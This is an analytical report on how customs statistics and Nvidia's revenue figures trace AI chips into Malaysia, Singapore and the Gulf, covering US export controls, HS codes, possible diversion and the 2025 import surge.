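# Chip Imports to Southeast Asia and the Gulf as Evidence of Where AI Computing Power Is Located

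## AI chips, their route to market and the US rules on exporting them

Since 2023, imports of AI processors and servers into Malaysia, its neighbours and the Gulf states have grown very fast. Governments and analysts read the figures as a sign of where AI computing power is gathering, and some also read them as a sign of smuggling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a surge in Malaysian imports of Nvidia processors from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025 prompted suspicion that buyers were acquiring chips without the licences US law requires. Judging between these readings requires knowing what the goods are, how they travel, and which sales the United States forbids.

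### AI chips, AI servers and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor used to train or run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the US company Nvidia; its rival AMD sells similar products. Both tasks consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a GPU does thousands of the individual multiplications at once. An AI server is a finished computer that holds several AI chips, often eight, along with ordinary processors, memory, networking equipment and power supplies. Most AI chips cross borders inside servers.

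Each generation of AI chips is much faster than the last, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that dominated the market in 2023. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, bases the conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second ("dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication and skips none). The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion of these per second. Dividing another chip's speed by that figure gives its value in H100-equivalents.

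| Nvidia chip | H100-equivalents per chip (approximate) | Licence needed for sale to China since |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.3 | October 2022 |
| H100 | 1 | October 2022 |
| H20 | 0.15 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 1 | its launch |
| B200 | 2.5 | its launch |

The H100-equivalent measures arithmetic and ignores memory, which matters a lot when a finished model is answering users. The H200 scores the same as the H100 although it has more and faster memory, and the H20 scores very low although Nvidia designed it with fast memory for that work. Prices are not proportional to H100-equivalents either. Epoch AI puts China's purchases of the H20 at almost $18 billion, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents. The same study values another batch, of about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, at $2.5 billion and 141,000 H100-equivalents. A dollar spent on the newer batch bought more than four times as much arithmetic.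 Import figures in dollars are therefore a poor guide to computing power unless one knows which chips they cover.

### From Taiwan to a data centre

The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's H200 chip in Taiwan, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Packaging then bonds the bare processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Much of that memory comes from South Korea, so parts of the chip have crossed a border before the chip is finished. TSMC or a specialist subcontractor may do the packaging and testing.

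A server maker then mounts the chip in a machine, usually with seven others. Server makers include Foxconn of Taiwan, Supermicro of the United States and the Chinese-controlled Lenovo, and the industry has factories in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia. Some also act as resellers. The Congressional Research Service describes Supermicro and Lenovo as authorised Nvidia partners that supply third parties, and adds that such resellers normally hold stocks well above current sales as a hedge against shortages. A chip can therefore spend months in a warehouse in a country where nobody intends to use it.

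The last leg takes the server to a data centre, for instance in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. On the shortest route, the server leaves a Taiwanese factory complete and crosses one border. A longer route crosses three. The chip goes from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico, the finished server flies to Singapore, and a lorry takes it over the causeway to Johor. Each crossing can add the same chip to another country's import total. But goods in transshipment, which pass through a country on the way to another, may never enter that country's import figures. If the owner later sells the server abroad, this re-export adds another crossing.

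US export controls can apply to a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule extends US export licensing to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, used the rule against Huawei's chip suppliers in 2020 and widened it to advanced computing in 2022. If exporting a chip would require a licence, re-exporting it later or transferring it to a new holder in the same country generally would too.

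### Why location matters, and where it stops mattering

A government with AI servers on its territory can tax and inspect them, decide how much electricity they get and, in the extreme case, shut them down or seize them. It also has some control over chips that are only passing through. Under the US arrangement for selling H200s to China, the chips had to enter the United States for testing between manufacture in Taiwan and delivery. According to the Congressional Research Service, this gave the US government the authority to refuse a shipment on security grounds and a way to collect a 25 per cent charge. The Chinese government could also hold up deliveries. After it withheld approval for large-scale imports, around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne.

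That stock also shows that chips in a place are not necessarily in use there, since the 600,000 H100-equivalents in Hong Kong were computing nothing. A chip's owner and user can also be in different countries from the chip itself. In September 2026 the Chinese company Tencent reportedly signed a five-year lease on several data centres in Southeast Asia belonging to the American company Oracle, to train models on Nvidia chips that it could not buy in China. The billing address may be in yet another country. Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's statement that products billed to Singapore are "almost always shipped elsewhere".

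How much the host's position matters is a matter of judgement. The host has the buildings and the power supply, but it depends on foreign companies for replacement chips and software, and the United States can block the supply of both. A remote customer controls neither the machines nor the territory, but it keeps the trained model.

### US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 BIS moved from restricting particular Chinese buyers to restricting a whole class of chip. Exporting Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China now required a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that fell outside the rule because it had cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

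The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in October, restricted Nvidia's earlier chips for China. Its new test relied on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A companion measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area. The rule also extended controls to more destination countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less processing power than the H100 but kept fast memory.

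The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered the whole world. It exempted 18 close partners of the United States, kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea, and put most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states, in a middle tier. It capped the total computing power companies could import into each middle-tier country, with a separate route for data centres that BIS had approved in advance. The aim was to stop China from building up computing power by proxy. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The text remained in the regulations until November 2026, but BIS never enforced it.

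On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that sales of its H20 chip to China now needed a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). That summer the Trump administration allowed sales again in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. By then the Chinese authorities had raised security objections to the H20, and they later restricted its import.

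On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the rule that followed on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within these limits, but the B200 is not, since its TPP is roughly 40,000 based on the ratio in the table. Exporters must also certify that US customers will face no delay, that shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what they ship for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test each shipment.

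Few chips were shipped at first. On 14 July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, Reuters in AsiaOne, 2026). Deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. The US terms reportedly restricted use of the chips outside China. Hong Kong would seem to satisfy both conditions, because it is outside the mainland but US export law counts it as part of China. However, reports on the chips held there describe them only as awaiting Beijing's approval.

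Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales and had resigned earlier that month, returned as chief executive on 23 November (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The licensing policy remains in place, but little or no trade is happening under it.

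### The rules for Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf

Before November 2026, whether a chip export needed a licence depended on both the destination and the home country of the buyer's parent company. Exports to the Gulf states needed one because of the destination. The 2023 rule applied to several of the groups into which US law sorts countries, including Country Group D:4, which contains Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Diffusion Rule made the legal text less clear, but BIS continued to decide Gulf cases. In November 2025 it approved exports to Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government, and to G42, an Emirati company, reportedly with conditions on security and on investment in the United States.

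Malaysia and Singapore were not on those lists, so a Malaysian or Singaporean company, or an American one operating there, could import the most advanced Nvidia chips without a US licence. A Chinese-owned company could not, because since 17 November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located. Some exporters began to doubt whether this requirement still applied after the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated 31 May 2026, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explained that it covered recipients in Singapore, the Emirates and Malaysia.

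Under these rules, a Chinese subsidiary in Johor needed a licence to buy an H100, but a Malaysian company there could buy a thousand without one and rent them to the subsidiary's parent over a network. In April 2026 Epoch AI described such remote access as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. BIS had warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies could break the law if the exporter knew of a prohibited end use. That was a much narrower restriction than a licence requirement. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for many of these rentals and for most shipments to Malaysia and Singapore.

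### Four explanations of an import surge

If a country's imports of AI servers rise tenfold in a year, one explanation is buildout, meaning that the chips are being installed in working data centres there for local or Western customers. In that case, the servers stay in the country, and its data centres and their electricity use should grow to match.

Chip imports and electricity use should grow in the same way whether or not the data center buildout serves Chinese customers through remote access. Customs records and electricity meters therefore can't distinguish the two cases. The difference is in the leases and cloud contracts, which are mostly private.

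Chips may also be imported for assembly and lawful re-export. Malaysia and Singapore have large electronics industries, and a factory there may import chips or part-built servers, finish the servers and ship them to a permitted buyer in, for example, the United States. Imports and exports then rise together, and little computing power stays in the country.

The remaining explanation is diversion, the transfer of chips to a buyer or country that US export controls bar from having them. Chips can be diverted without leaving the country that imported them, although people usually picture crates shipped to China under a false description. If a Malaysian importer hands servers in Johor to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company without a licence, it has diverted them, even though they stay in Johor and add to Malaysia's data-centre capacity.

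The explanation that fits a shipment can change over time. For example, 100 servers with 800 B200 chips, about 2,000 H100-equivalents, might reach Johor in early 2025 for a Singaporean cloud company with European clients. A year later the clients leave and a company in Beijing rents the machines. In 2027 the cloud company buys newer servers and sells the old ones to a broker, who sends them to Shenzhen. The 2025 customs entry remains accurate throughout, but the correct explanation changes from buildout for Western customers in 2025 to remote access in 2026 and diversion in 2027.

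Oracle reportedly cancelled its lease with Tencent in November 2026, two months after signing it, under pressure from the Trump administration. The intended user of the data centres changed, but the servers stayed where they were. Chips shipped in breach of the rules can also remain in open use. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that under the May 2026 guidance, data centres that had received chips without a valid licence did not have to stop using them until BIS gave further notice.

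## How customs and company accounts record an AI chip

When an AI server is shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, the exporter files a declaration with Taiwanese customs and the importer files another with Malaysian customs. Each declaration lists a product number, a short description, a quantity, a value and a partner country. Statistical offices add up the declarations that share a product number and a partner country, and publish the monthly total value. The published figures omit the description, which is the only field where a name like "B200" might appear.

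That number is an HS code, from the Harmonized System that nearly all customs authorities share. Its first four digits are the heading, such as 8471 for computers or 8473 for their parts, and the next two are the subheading. These six digits mean the same in every country that uses the system. Countries then add their own digits, for a total of up to ten in the United States and eleven in Taiwan. A distinction made only in one country's extra digits does not appear in other countries' figures.

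### Which codes hold AI hardware

No six-digit customs code covers only AI chips. The hardware falls under at least four codes, depending largely on how fully it is assembled.

| HS code | Scope | AI hardware | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers in the form of integrated circuits | Packaged GPUs not yet on a board | Chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers |
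| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator boards | Memory modules, cryptocurrency-mining boards, some graphics hardware |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Possibly accelerator boards | Gaming and workstation graphics cards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers, their trays and whole racks | Ordinary servers, PC motherboards with a processor |

The evidence is best for finished machines. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling dated 31 March, covers Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, plus cooling, power and networking equipment. The agency classified both the rack and the separate trays under tariff subheading 8471.50.

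Three days later, the agency gave an ordinary-sounding server the same ten-digit US code as the rack, 8471.50.0150, in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026). In July it gave the code to a motherboard for a small PC, with an AMD processor and 32 gigabytes of memory, in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026). The practice goes back to at least 2019, when the server maker ZT Systems received that code for a motherboard from China. Even the ten-digit US code therefore does not separate a machine costing millions of dollars from a component of a desktop computer. Some servers fall outside 8471.50, because a computer with input and output units in the same housing belongs in 8471.41, and one presented as a system of several units belongs in 8471.49.

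The agency usually classifies boards under subheading 8473.30. It did so for an AI accelerator from the American company SambaNova in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), and kept that classification in a corrected ruling eleven days later. It did the same for an external graphics processor in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025).

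Officials sometimes disagree about which tariff code applies. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (Wang, 2026), the US Court of International Trade ruled on the CMP 170HX, an Nvidia board built for mining cryptocurrency. It uses the GA100, the same processor design as the A100. Customs had classified the board as a computer part under 8473.30. When the importer sued over duties, the government's lawyers argued for 8543.90, a residual code for parts of electrical machines. They said the importer's servers only mined cryptocurrency and so were not freely programmable computers. The judge disagreed because the owner could install another operating system. The judge also held that the board was a part of the computer, since it did not work until plugged into a machine with an ordinary processor. The same reasoning seems to fit most AI accelerator boards, but more than four years passed between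 the imports and the judgment. In that time, two importers acting in good faith could have filed the same board under different codes.

The evidence for 8471.80 is weaker. In April 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI computing power, wrote that Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under this code showed "patterns consistent with AI chips". *GPU Graphics Processing Card*, a tariff guide from the software vendor Wove, puts plug-in graphics cards for gaming and workstations under the same code. A vendor's guide carries less weight than a ruling, and the American rulings on comparable hardware point to 8473.30, but Taiwanese exporters follow Taiwanese practice, which may differ. The surge under 8471.80 could consist of accelerators, gaming cards or both, though its size and timing suggest accelerators.

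The code for bare chips, 8542.31, is the least useful in Southeast Asia. Malaysia packages and tests chips for the whole electronics industry, so a GPU would be hard to find among its other processors. People also use "GPU" for both the chip and the entire board, as the parties in *Atlas Power* did, but customs classifies the two under different headings.

### What Taiwan's figures can separate

Most of the servers that reach Malaysia come from Taiwan, so the detail in Taiwan's figures matters a lot. The April 2025 Tom's Hardware article *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* used public data from Taiwan's International Trade Administration that stopped at the four-digit heading. At that level, a cheap laptop and an Nvidia server are counted in the same total. According to the article, Nvidia files its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, but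 four-digit data doesn't show these six-digit codes.

Six-digit codes would solve part of the problem, because laptops have their own subheading, 8471.30. Taiwan has figures at that level, and Heim's reading of 8471.80 depended on them. The extra digits Taiwan adds to its codes can narrow the range of goods further, but Malaysia's figures have no matching subdivision to check the result against.

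Published totals for the same category also differ. Tom's Hardware put Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.87 billion in March 2025, against $402 million a year earlier. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gave $2.40 billion and $161 million for the same months under the same label. TrendForce's figure is higher for 2025 but lower for 2024, so neither series can be a subset of the other. The two articles must have used different codes or different versions of the data. TrendForce's headline also described a total from Taiwanese trade data as "NVIDIA GPU imports", although HS codes do not distinguish brands.

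TrendForce then compared Malaysia's imports with Nvidia's revenue and arrived at 13 per cent. That comparison overstates Nvidia's share of the trade even if every machine contains its chips. A server's customs value includes the memory, the chassis and the server maker's profit, while Nvidia's revenue from the same machine may cover only the chips.

### Errors that inflate the apparent stock of chips, and errors that deflate it

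All four codes include other goods, so the total under any of them overstates the trade in AI hardware. Counting only 8471.50 also causes an undercount, because it leaves out boards under 8473.30 and bare chips under 8542.31. Changes over time are more reliable than levels, because trade in ordinary servers and laptops rarely multiplies within a year. When a code's total rises tenfold, AI hardware probably accounts for most of the increase.

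Customs forms record the value of a shipment but not how many operations per second the chips can perform. The US tariff counts goods under 8471.50 by number, but one "unit" can be a small motherboard or a rack of 72 GPUs. Analysts therefore estimate the number of chips by dividing the dollar total by an assumed price. If that price is wrong, the estimate of chips can be too high while the estimate of computing power is too low, or the reverse.

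Suppose a company spends $300 million on servers with eight B200 chips each, at an illustrative price of $400,000 per server. It gets 750 servers with 6,000 chips, which have the computing power of 15,000 H100s. An analyst who sees only the $300 million, and assumes it bought eight-chip H100 servers at $250,000 each, would infer 1,200 servers with 9,600 H100s. That estimate is 60 per cent too high for chips and 36 per cent too low for computing power.

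The products imported under the customs code have also changed, and their unit prices have risen. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its filing for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, described a move from systems of the H100's generation to "full-scale datacenter solutions" built on the newer Blackwell chips. A complete rack includes more equipment other than processors. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), networking products brought in $31.4 billion of its $193.7 billion in data-centre revenue that year, or 16 per cent, up from 11 per cent the year before. If more expensive systems drive part of the growth in import values, the growth in dollars overstates the growth in the number of chips. It can still understate the growth in computing power, because each new chip is much more powerful.

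Adding up countries' import figures can count the same chip twice, as with the rack in the March 2026 ruling. A factory in Mexico imports the compute trays from Taiwan, mounts them in the rack, connects the cooling, power and network equipment, and ships the finished rack to the United States. The same 72 GPUs appear in both Mexican and American imports, so adding the two countries' figures gives 144.

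Leaving out the code for parts does not fix this problem, because trays and finished racks share 8471.50. A different problem arises when a factory starts from accelerator boards. The boards arrive under 8473.30 and leave inside servers under 8471.50, so the country seems to accumulate parts while exporting servers it never imported. Both problems inflate estimates based on gross imports. Subtracting exports across all the relevant codes makes the estimate more accurate but tends to overcorrect, because an exported server is worth more than the boards inside it.

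**Origin and dispatch.** Import figures commonly list the country of origin, where the goods are considered to have been made, while export figures list the destination. The country of dispatch, which the goods left from, may be neither the origin nor the seller's home country. Under US law, assembly changes a product's origin for trade-remedy duties only if it produces an article with a new name, character or use. Customs and Border Protection decided that the Mexican factory's work did not meet this test, so the rack's origin was Taiwan. In the same letter, the agency treated the rack as a North American product for preferential tariffs, because the trade agreement has a special provision for digital processing units. Neither origin shows the route the rack took.

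This changes which trading partner a country's imports are attributed to, but not their total. Direct trade with Taiwan looks larger, and trade through assembly countries looks smaller. It inflates the apparent stock only when someone combines both kinds of record, for instance by adding together Mexico's server exports to Malaysia and Malaysia's imports of Taiwanese origin, which may already include those servers. It also makes exporters' and importers' figures differ even when both sides report honestly, which affects comparisons between China's and Malaysia's records.

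A free zone is an area where goods can arrive without going through the usual import procedure. The mining boards in *Atlas Power* entered an American foreign trade zone from China in the autumn of 2021, and the importer filed separate entries to bring them into the domestic market. Some import statistics count goods when they reach the zone, while others count them only when they leave it for the domestic market. Under the second method, servers in a data centre inside a free zone could run for years without adding to the host country's import total, which would make the country's stock of chips look smaller than it is.

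Import totals exclude transshipped cargo, which is correct for measuring where chips are, since a server that only passes through Singapore is not part of Singapore's stock. But this also means that the transit country's published figures don't show the route or any sign that goods have taken it to a forbidden buyer.

**False descriptions.** A smuggler who declares AI servers under another heading, or understates their value, lowers the total under 8471.50. A false destination raises the total for the country named. If a Taiwanese exporter writes "Malaysia" on the form for a machine that will go straight on to China, Taiwan's figures record it as an export to Malaysia. Someone could also describe a server with eight B200s as an ordinary server without changing the monthly total, because both belong in 8471.50. An inspector might catch this from the value per machine or by opening the box.

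### Sales billed to Singapore and goods delivered there

Nvidia also publishes its revenue by country. Unlike the customs data, these figures contain no laptops from other manufacturers, but they are based on the customer's country rather than the place of delivery. Singapore is the clearest example of the difference.

In the fiscal year that ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore, 18 per cent of its revenue and more than ten times the figure two years earlier. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion worth of goods went elsewhere. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing.

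The Singaporean government gave a similar account in a statement to parliament by Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry (Gao and Heijmans, 2025, *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says*). In the three months to October 2024, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's sales by billing, but physical deliveries there came to less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. Most of the delivered products went to large enterprises and the government. The remaining billed sales involved no shipment into the country, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). Tan spoke while US officials were looking into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Nvidia indicated that it did not think DeepSeek had broken the export controls.

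Both accounts support the main point that the billing figure does not measure how many chips are in Singapore. Nvidia's shipment figure is also limited, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers. When it delivers a chip to a factory in Taiwan and the factory sends the finished server to Singapore, Nvidia's own shipment has gone to Taiwan. The Nvidia hardware that reached Singapore that year could therefore have exceeded the 2 per cent.

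### Nvidia's switch to customers' headquarters

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in October 2025, Nvidia stopped assigning revenue by billing address and began using the location of the customer's headquarters. It said this gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". Nvidia no longer listed Singapore separately. It also recalculated earlier years, so figures for fiscal 2025 are available under both methods.

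| Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025 | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | within "Other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

In *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, kakashiii111, a pseudonymous commentator who had followed the Singapore figures for years, called the change an accounting trick that made "inconvenient export flows disappear". By this account, the Singapore figure had reached $10.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025, the last quarter with a separate line for Singapore.

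The objection is partly right, because outsiders lost a series that showed how fast buyers were moving their purchasing to Singapore. But the old line had never recorded exports to Singapore, and the new method provided evidence about Chinese buyers. The China line rose by $7.9 billion when Nvidia recalculated it, which means that companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong had been billed at least that much elsewhere. This supports kakashiii111's broader suspicion that Chinese companies buy through foreign addresses. It does not establish that any sale was illegal, since the total includes gaming cards and chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to Chinese customers at the time. It also does not show how much of the billing went through Singapore or where the goods ended up.

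According to kakashiii111, Nvidia had also said that 99 per cent of the customers invoicing through Singapore were American. The recalculated US total rose by $16.2 billion, less than the $23.7 billion previously listed under Singapore. This is still compatible with the 99 per cent claim, because sales to foreign companies billed at American addresses would have moved out of the US total at the same time, and the published totals show only the net change. The claim also dates from the following fiscal year.

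By August 2026 the geographic table was even less useful for locating chips. For the quarter that ended on 26 July, Nvidia (2026) assigned $60.1 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue to the United States, $27.0 billion to Taiwan and $7.9 billion to China including Hong Kong. The remaining $1.3 billion covered customers with headquarters in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Southeast Asia and the Gulf. This does not mean that only 1.3 per cent of Nvidia's products went to those regions, because the table sorts revenue by the direct customer's headquarters, and the company warned that the end customer and the shipping location might be elsewhere.

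Because sales are recorded by direct customer, chips bought by a Taiwanese server maker count as a Taiwanese sale even when an American cloud company has ordered the finished machines. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe. That estimate comes closer to identifying who uses the chips, but chips in an American company's data centre in Johor would still count as American.

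### One order in several sets of records

The hypothetical $300 million order shows how the records differ. An American cloud company buys the 750 servers from Nvidia and has the bill sent to its subsidiary in Singapore. A factory in Taiwan ships the complete servers directly to Malaysia, where the company installs them in Johor. All the declarations are truthful, and the servers stay in Johor.

If the subsidiary formally imported the servers into Singapore before sending them on, Singapore would record $300 million in imports and $300 million in re-exports. In the last row of the table, the seller is instead a Taiwanese server maker that bought the chips from Nvidia for an assumed $200 million. No row shows the number of chips (6,000) or their computing power (15,000 H100-equivalents).

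| Record | Amount | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports, under 8471.50 | $300 million | Malaysia, as destination |
| Singapore's imports | Nothing | None |
| Malaysia's imports, under 8471.50 | $300 million plus freight and insurance | Taiwan, as origin |
| US imports and exports | Nothing | None |
| Nvidia's revenue by billing address (the method until mid-2025) | $300 million | Singapore |
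| Nvidia's revenue by headquarters (the method since then) | $300 million | United States |
| Nvidia's revenue by headquarters, if a Taiwanese server maker sells the machines | $200 million | Taiwan |

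## The import surge in Malaysia and neighbouring countries

Public concern about Malaysia began with figures from Taiwan's International Trade Administration. Taiwan exported $3.4 million worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the rise began abruptly in December 2023. That was a few weeks after the United States extended its licence requirements to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The totals cover all of heading 8471, so they include laptops as well as AI servers.

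A month later kakashiii111, a commentator who later criticised Nvidia's change of accounting method, posted a chart of Malaysia's imports from Taiwan that he labelled "GPU" imports. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* put them at $1.12 billion in January, $627 million in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April. The four-month total was $6.45 billion, compared with TrendForce's figure of $4.88 billion for all of 2024.

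### Why the figures for March 2025 differ

| Published series | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems (Tom's Hardware) | $3.4 million | $402 million | $1.87 billion | 55,117% in two years |
| Computer systems (TrendForce) | not given | $161 million | $2.40 billion | 1,390% in one year |
| "GPU imports" (Tom's Hardware) | about $56 million | not given | $1.96 billion | about 3,400% in two years |

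The $56 million is calculated from the reported growth rate. TrendForce's article uses two of the three series. It gives $2.40 billion for March, but its four-month total of $6.45 billion is correct only if the March figure is $1.96 billion.

The series use different codes. They may also differ because statistical offices revise recent months' figures as late declarations arrive, and because only some totals include foreign goods that Taiwan re-exports. The articles give too little detail to tell which of these causes applies.

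Taiwanese exporters and American importers seem to have filed much of the same hardware under different customs codes in 2025. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) gives both countries' records of Taiwan's exports to the United States from January to July of that year. Under 8471.80, the code for "other units" of computers, Taiwan recorded $32.7 billion of exports, while the United States recorded only $8.8 billion of imports. Under 8473.30, the code for parts, Taiwan recorded $9.6 billion and the United States $23.0 billion. The totals for these two codes and 8471.50 together were close, at $61.5 billion and $59.4 billion. Since US customs usually puts accelerator boards under 8473.30, this mismatch supports Lennart Heim's view that Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under 8471.80 were AI chips.

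The growth percentages are much less informative than the dollar amounts. Two of the series start only about $53 million apart in March 2023, yet one shows growth of 55,117 per cent and the other 3,400 per cent. A single delivery of roughly 200 H100 servers, at $250,000 each, would cover that difference in starting values. The dollar increases are more consistent. Between March 2024 and March 2025, Taiwan's monthly sales to Malaysia rose by $1.5 billion in one series and $2.2 billion in another, both large increases.

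Malaysia's own statistics show a smaller rise. Imports from Taiwan reached RM60.5 billion in the first five months of 2025, up 40.3 per cent, according to The Star's *Malaysia-Taiwan trade surges 36.8%* (2025). That is an increase of about $4 billion for all goods, and computers alone probably added more than that in the Taiwanese data. Either Malaysia bought less of other goods from Taiwan, or some of the machines are missing from its recorded imports from Taiwan, perhaps because they entered free zones or because customs recorded another country of origin.

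### Reactions in the spring of 2025

American officials were worried before these figures appeared. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to the country. He said Washington wanted servers to reach their intended destination and not "suddenly move to another ship". According to Fortune, Zafrul had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules for data centres. Singapore had recently charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end users, and the servers were suspected of having gone on to Malaysia and of being meant for China.

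In June the Malaysian government said it was verifying a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home (Fortune, 2025). In that account the chips stayed in Malaysia. Neither government response confirmed that imported chips were leaving for China.

Nvidia had answered similar questions about Singapore by distinguishing where its products are billed from where they are delivered. That distinction does not explain Malaysia's import surge, because Taiwan's export records list the declared destination of the goods.

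Opinion outside government was divided. In his post of 15 April, Heim offered two explanations: a rush to buy before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 15 May, or processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere. TrendForce used the phrase "China rerouting fears" in its headline. Economists at the Dutch bank ING, looking at Taiwan's April trade with all of Southeast Asia, asked whether the surge was a "short-term blip" exaggerated by comparison with a weak month a year earlier.

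### What happened after April 2025

The import surge lasted, although Malaysia's share of it changed. The best continuous record is of Taiwan's exports to members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center compiles it from the trade administration's data in *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics April 2025* (2025) and later issues. Computers account for much of the series' movement, although it includes all goods. In April 2025 Taiwan's exports to Malaysia came to $4.24 billion. The $2.74 billion of "GPU imports" would be almost two-thirds of that, leaving about $1.5 billion for everything else.

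Taiwan's exports to Malaysia were $3.6 billion in March 2025. After peaking in April, they fell to $2.6 billion in May and $2.5 billion in June, then recovered to $3.7 billion in August. They were $3.0 billion in September, $3.5 billion in October and $2.9 billion in November. Over the whole of 2025 they grew 89.6 per cent, according to ING's *Taiwan's 2025 trade surplus nearly doubles amid AI-driven demand* (2026).

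| Taiwan's exports of all goods ($ billion) | To Malaysia | To Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| August 2025 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| December 2025 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| January 2026 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| February 2026 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| March 2026 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| April 2026 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| May 2026 | 3.5 | 9.5 |

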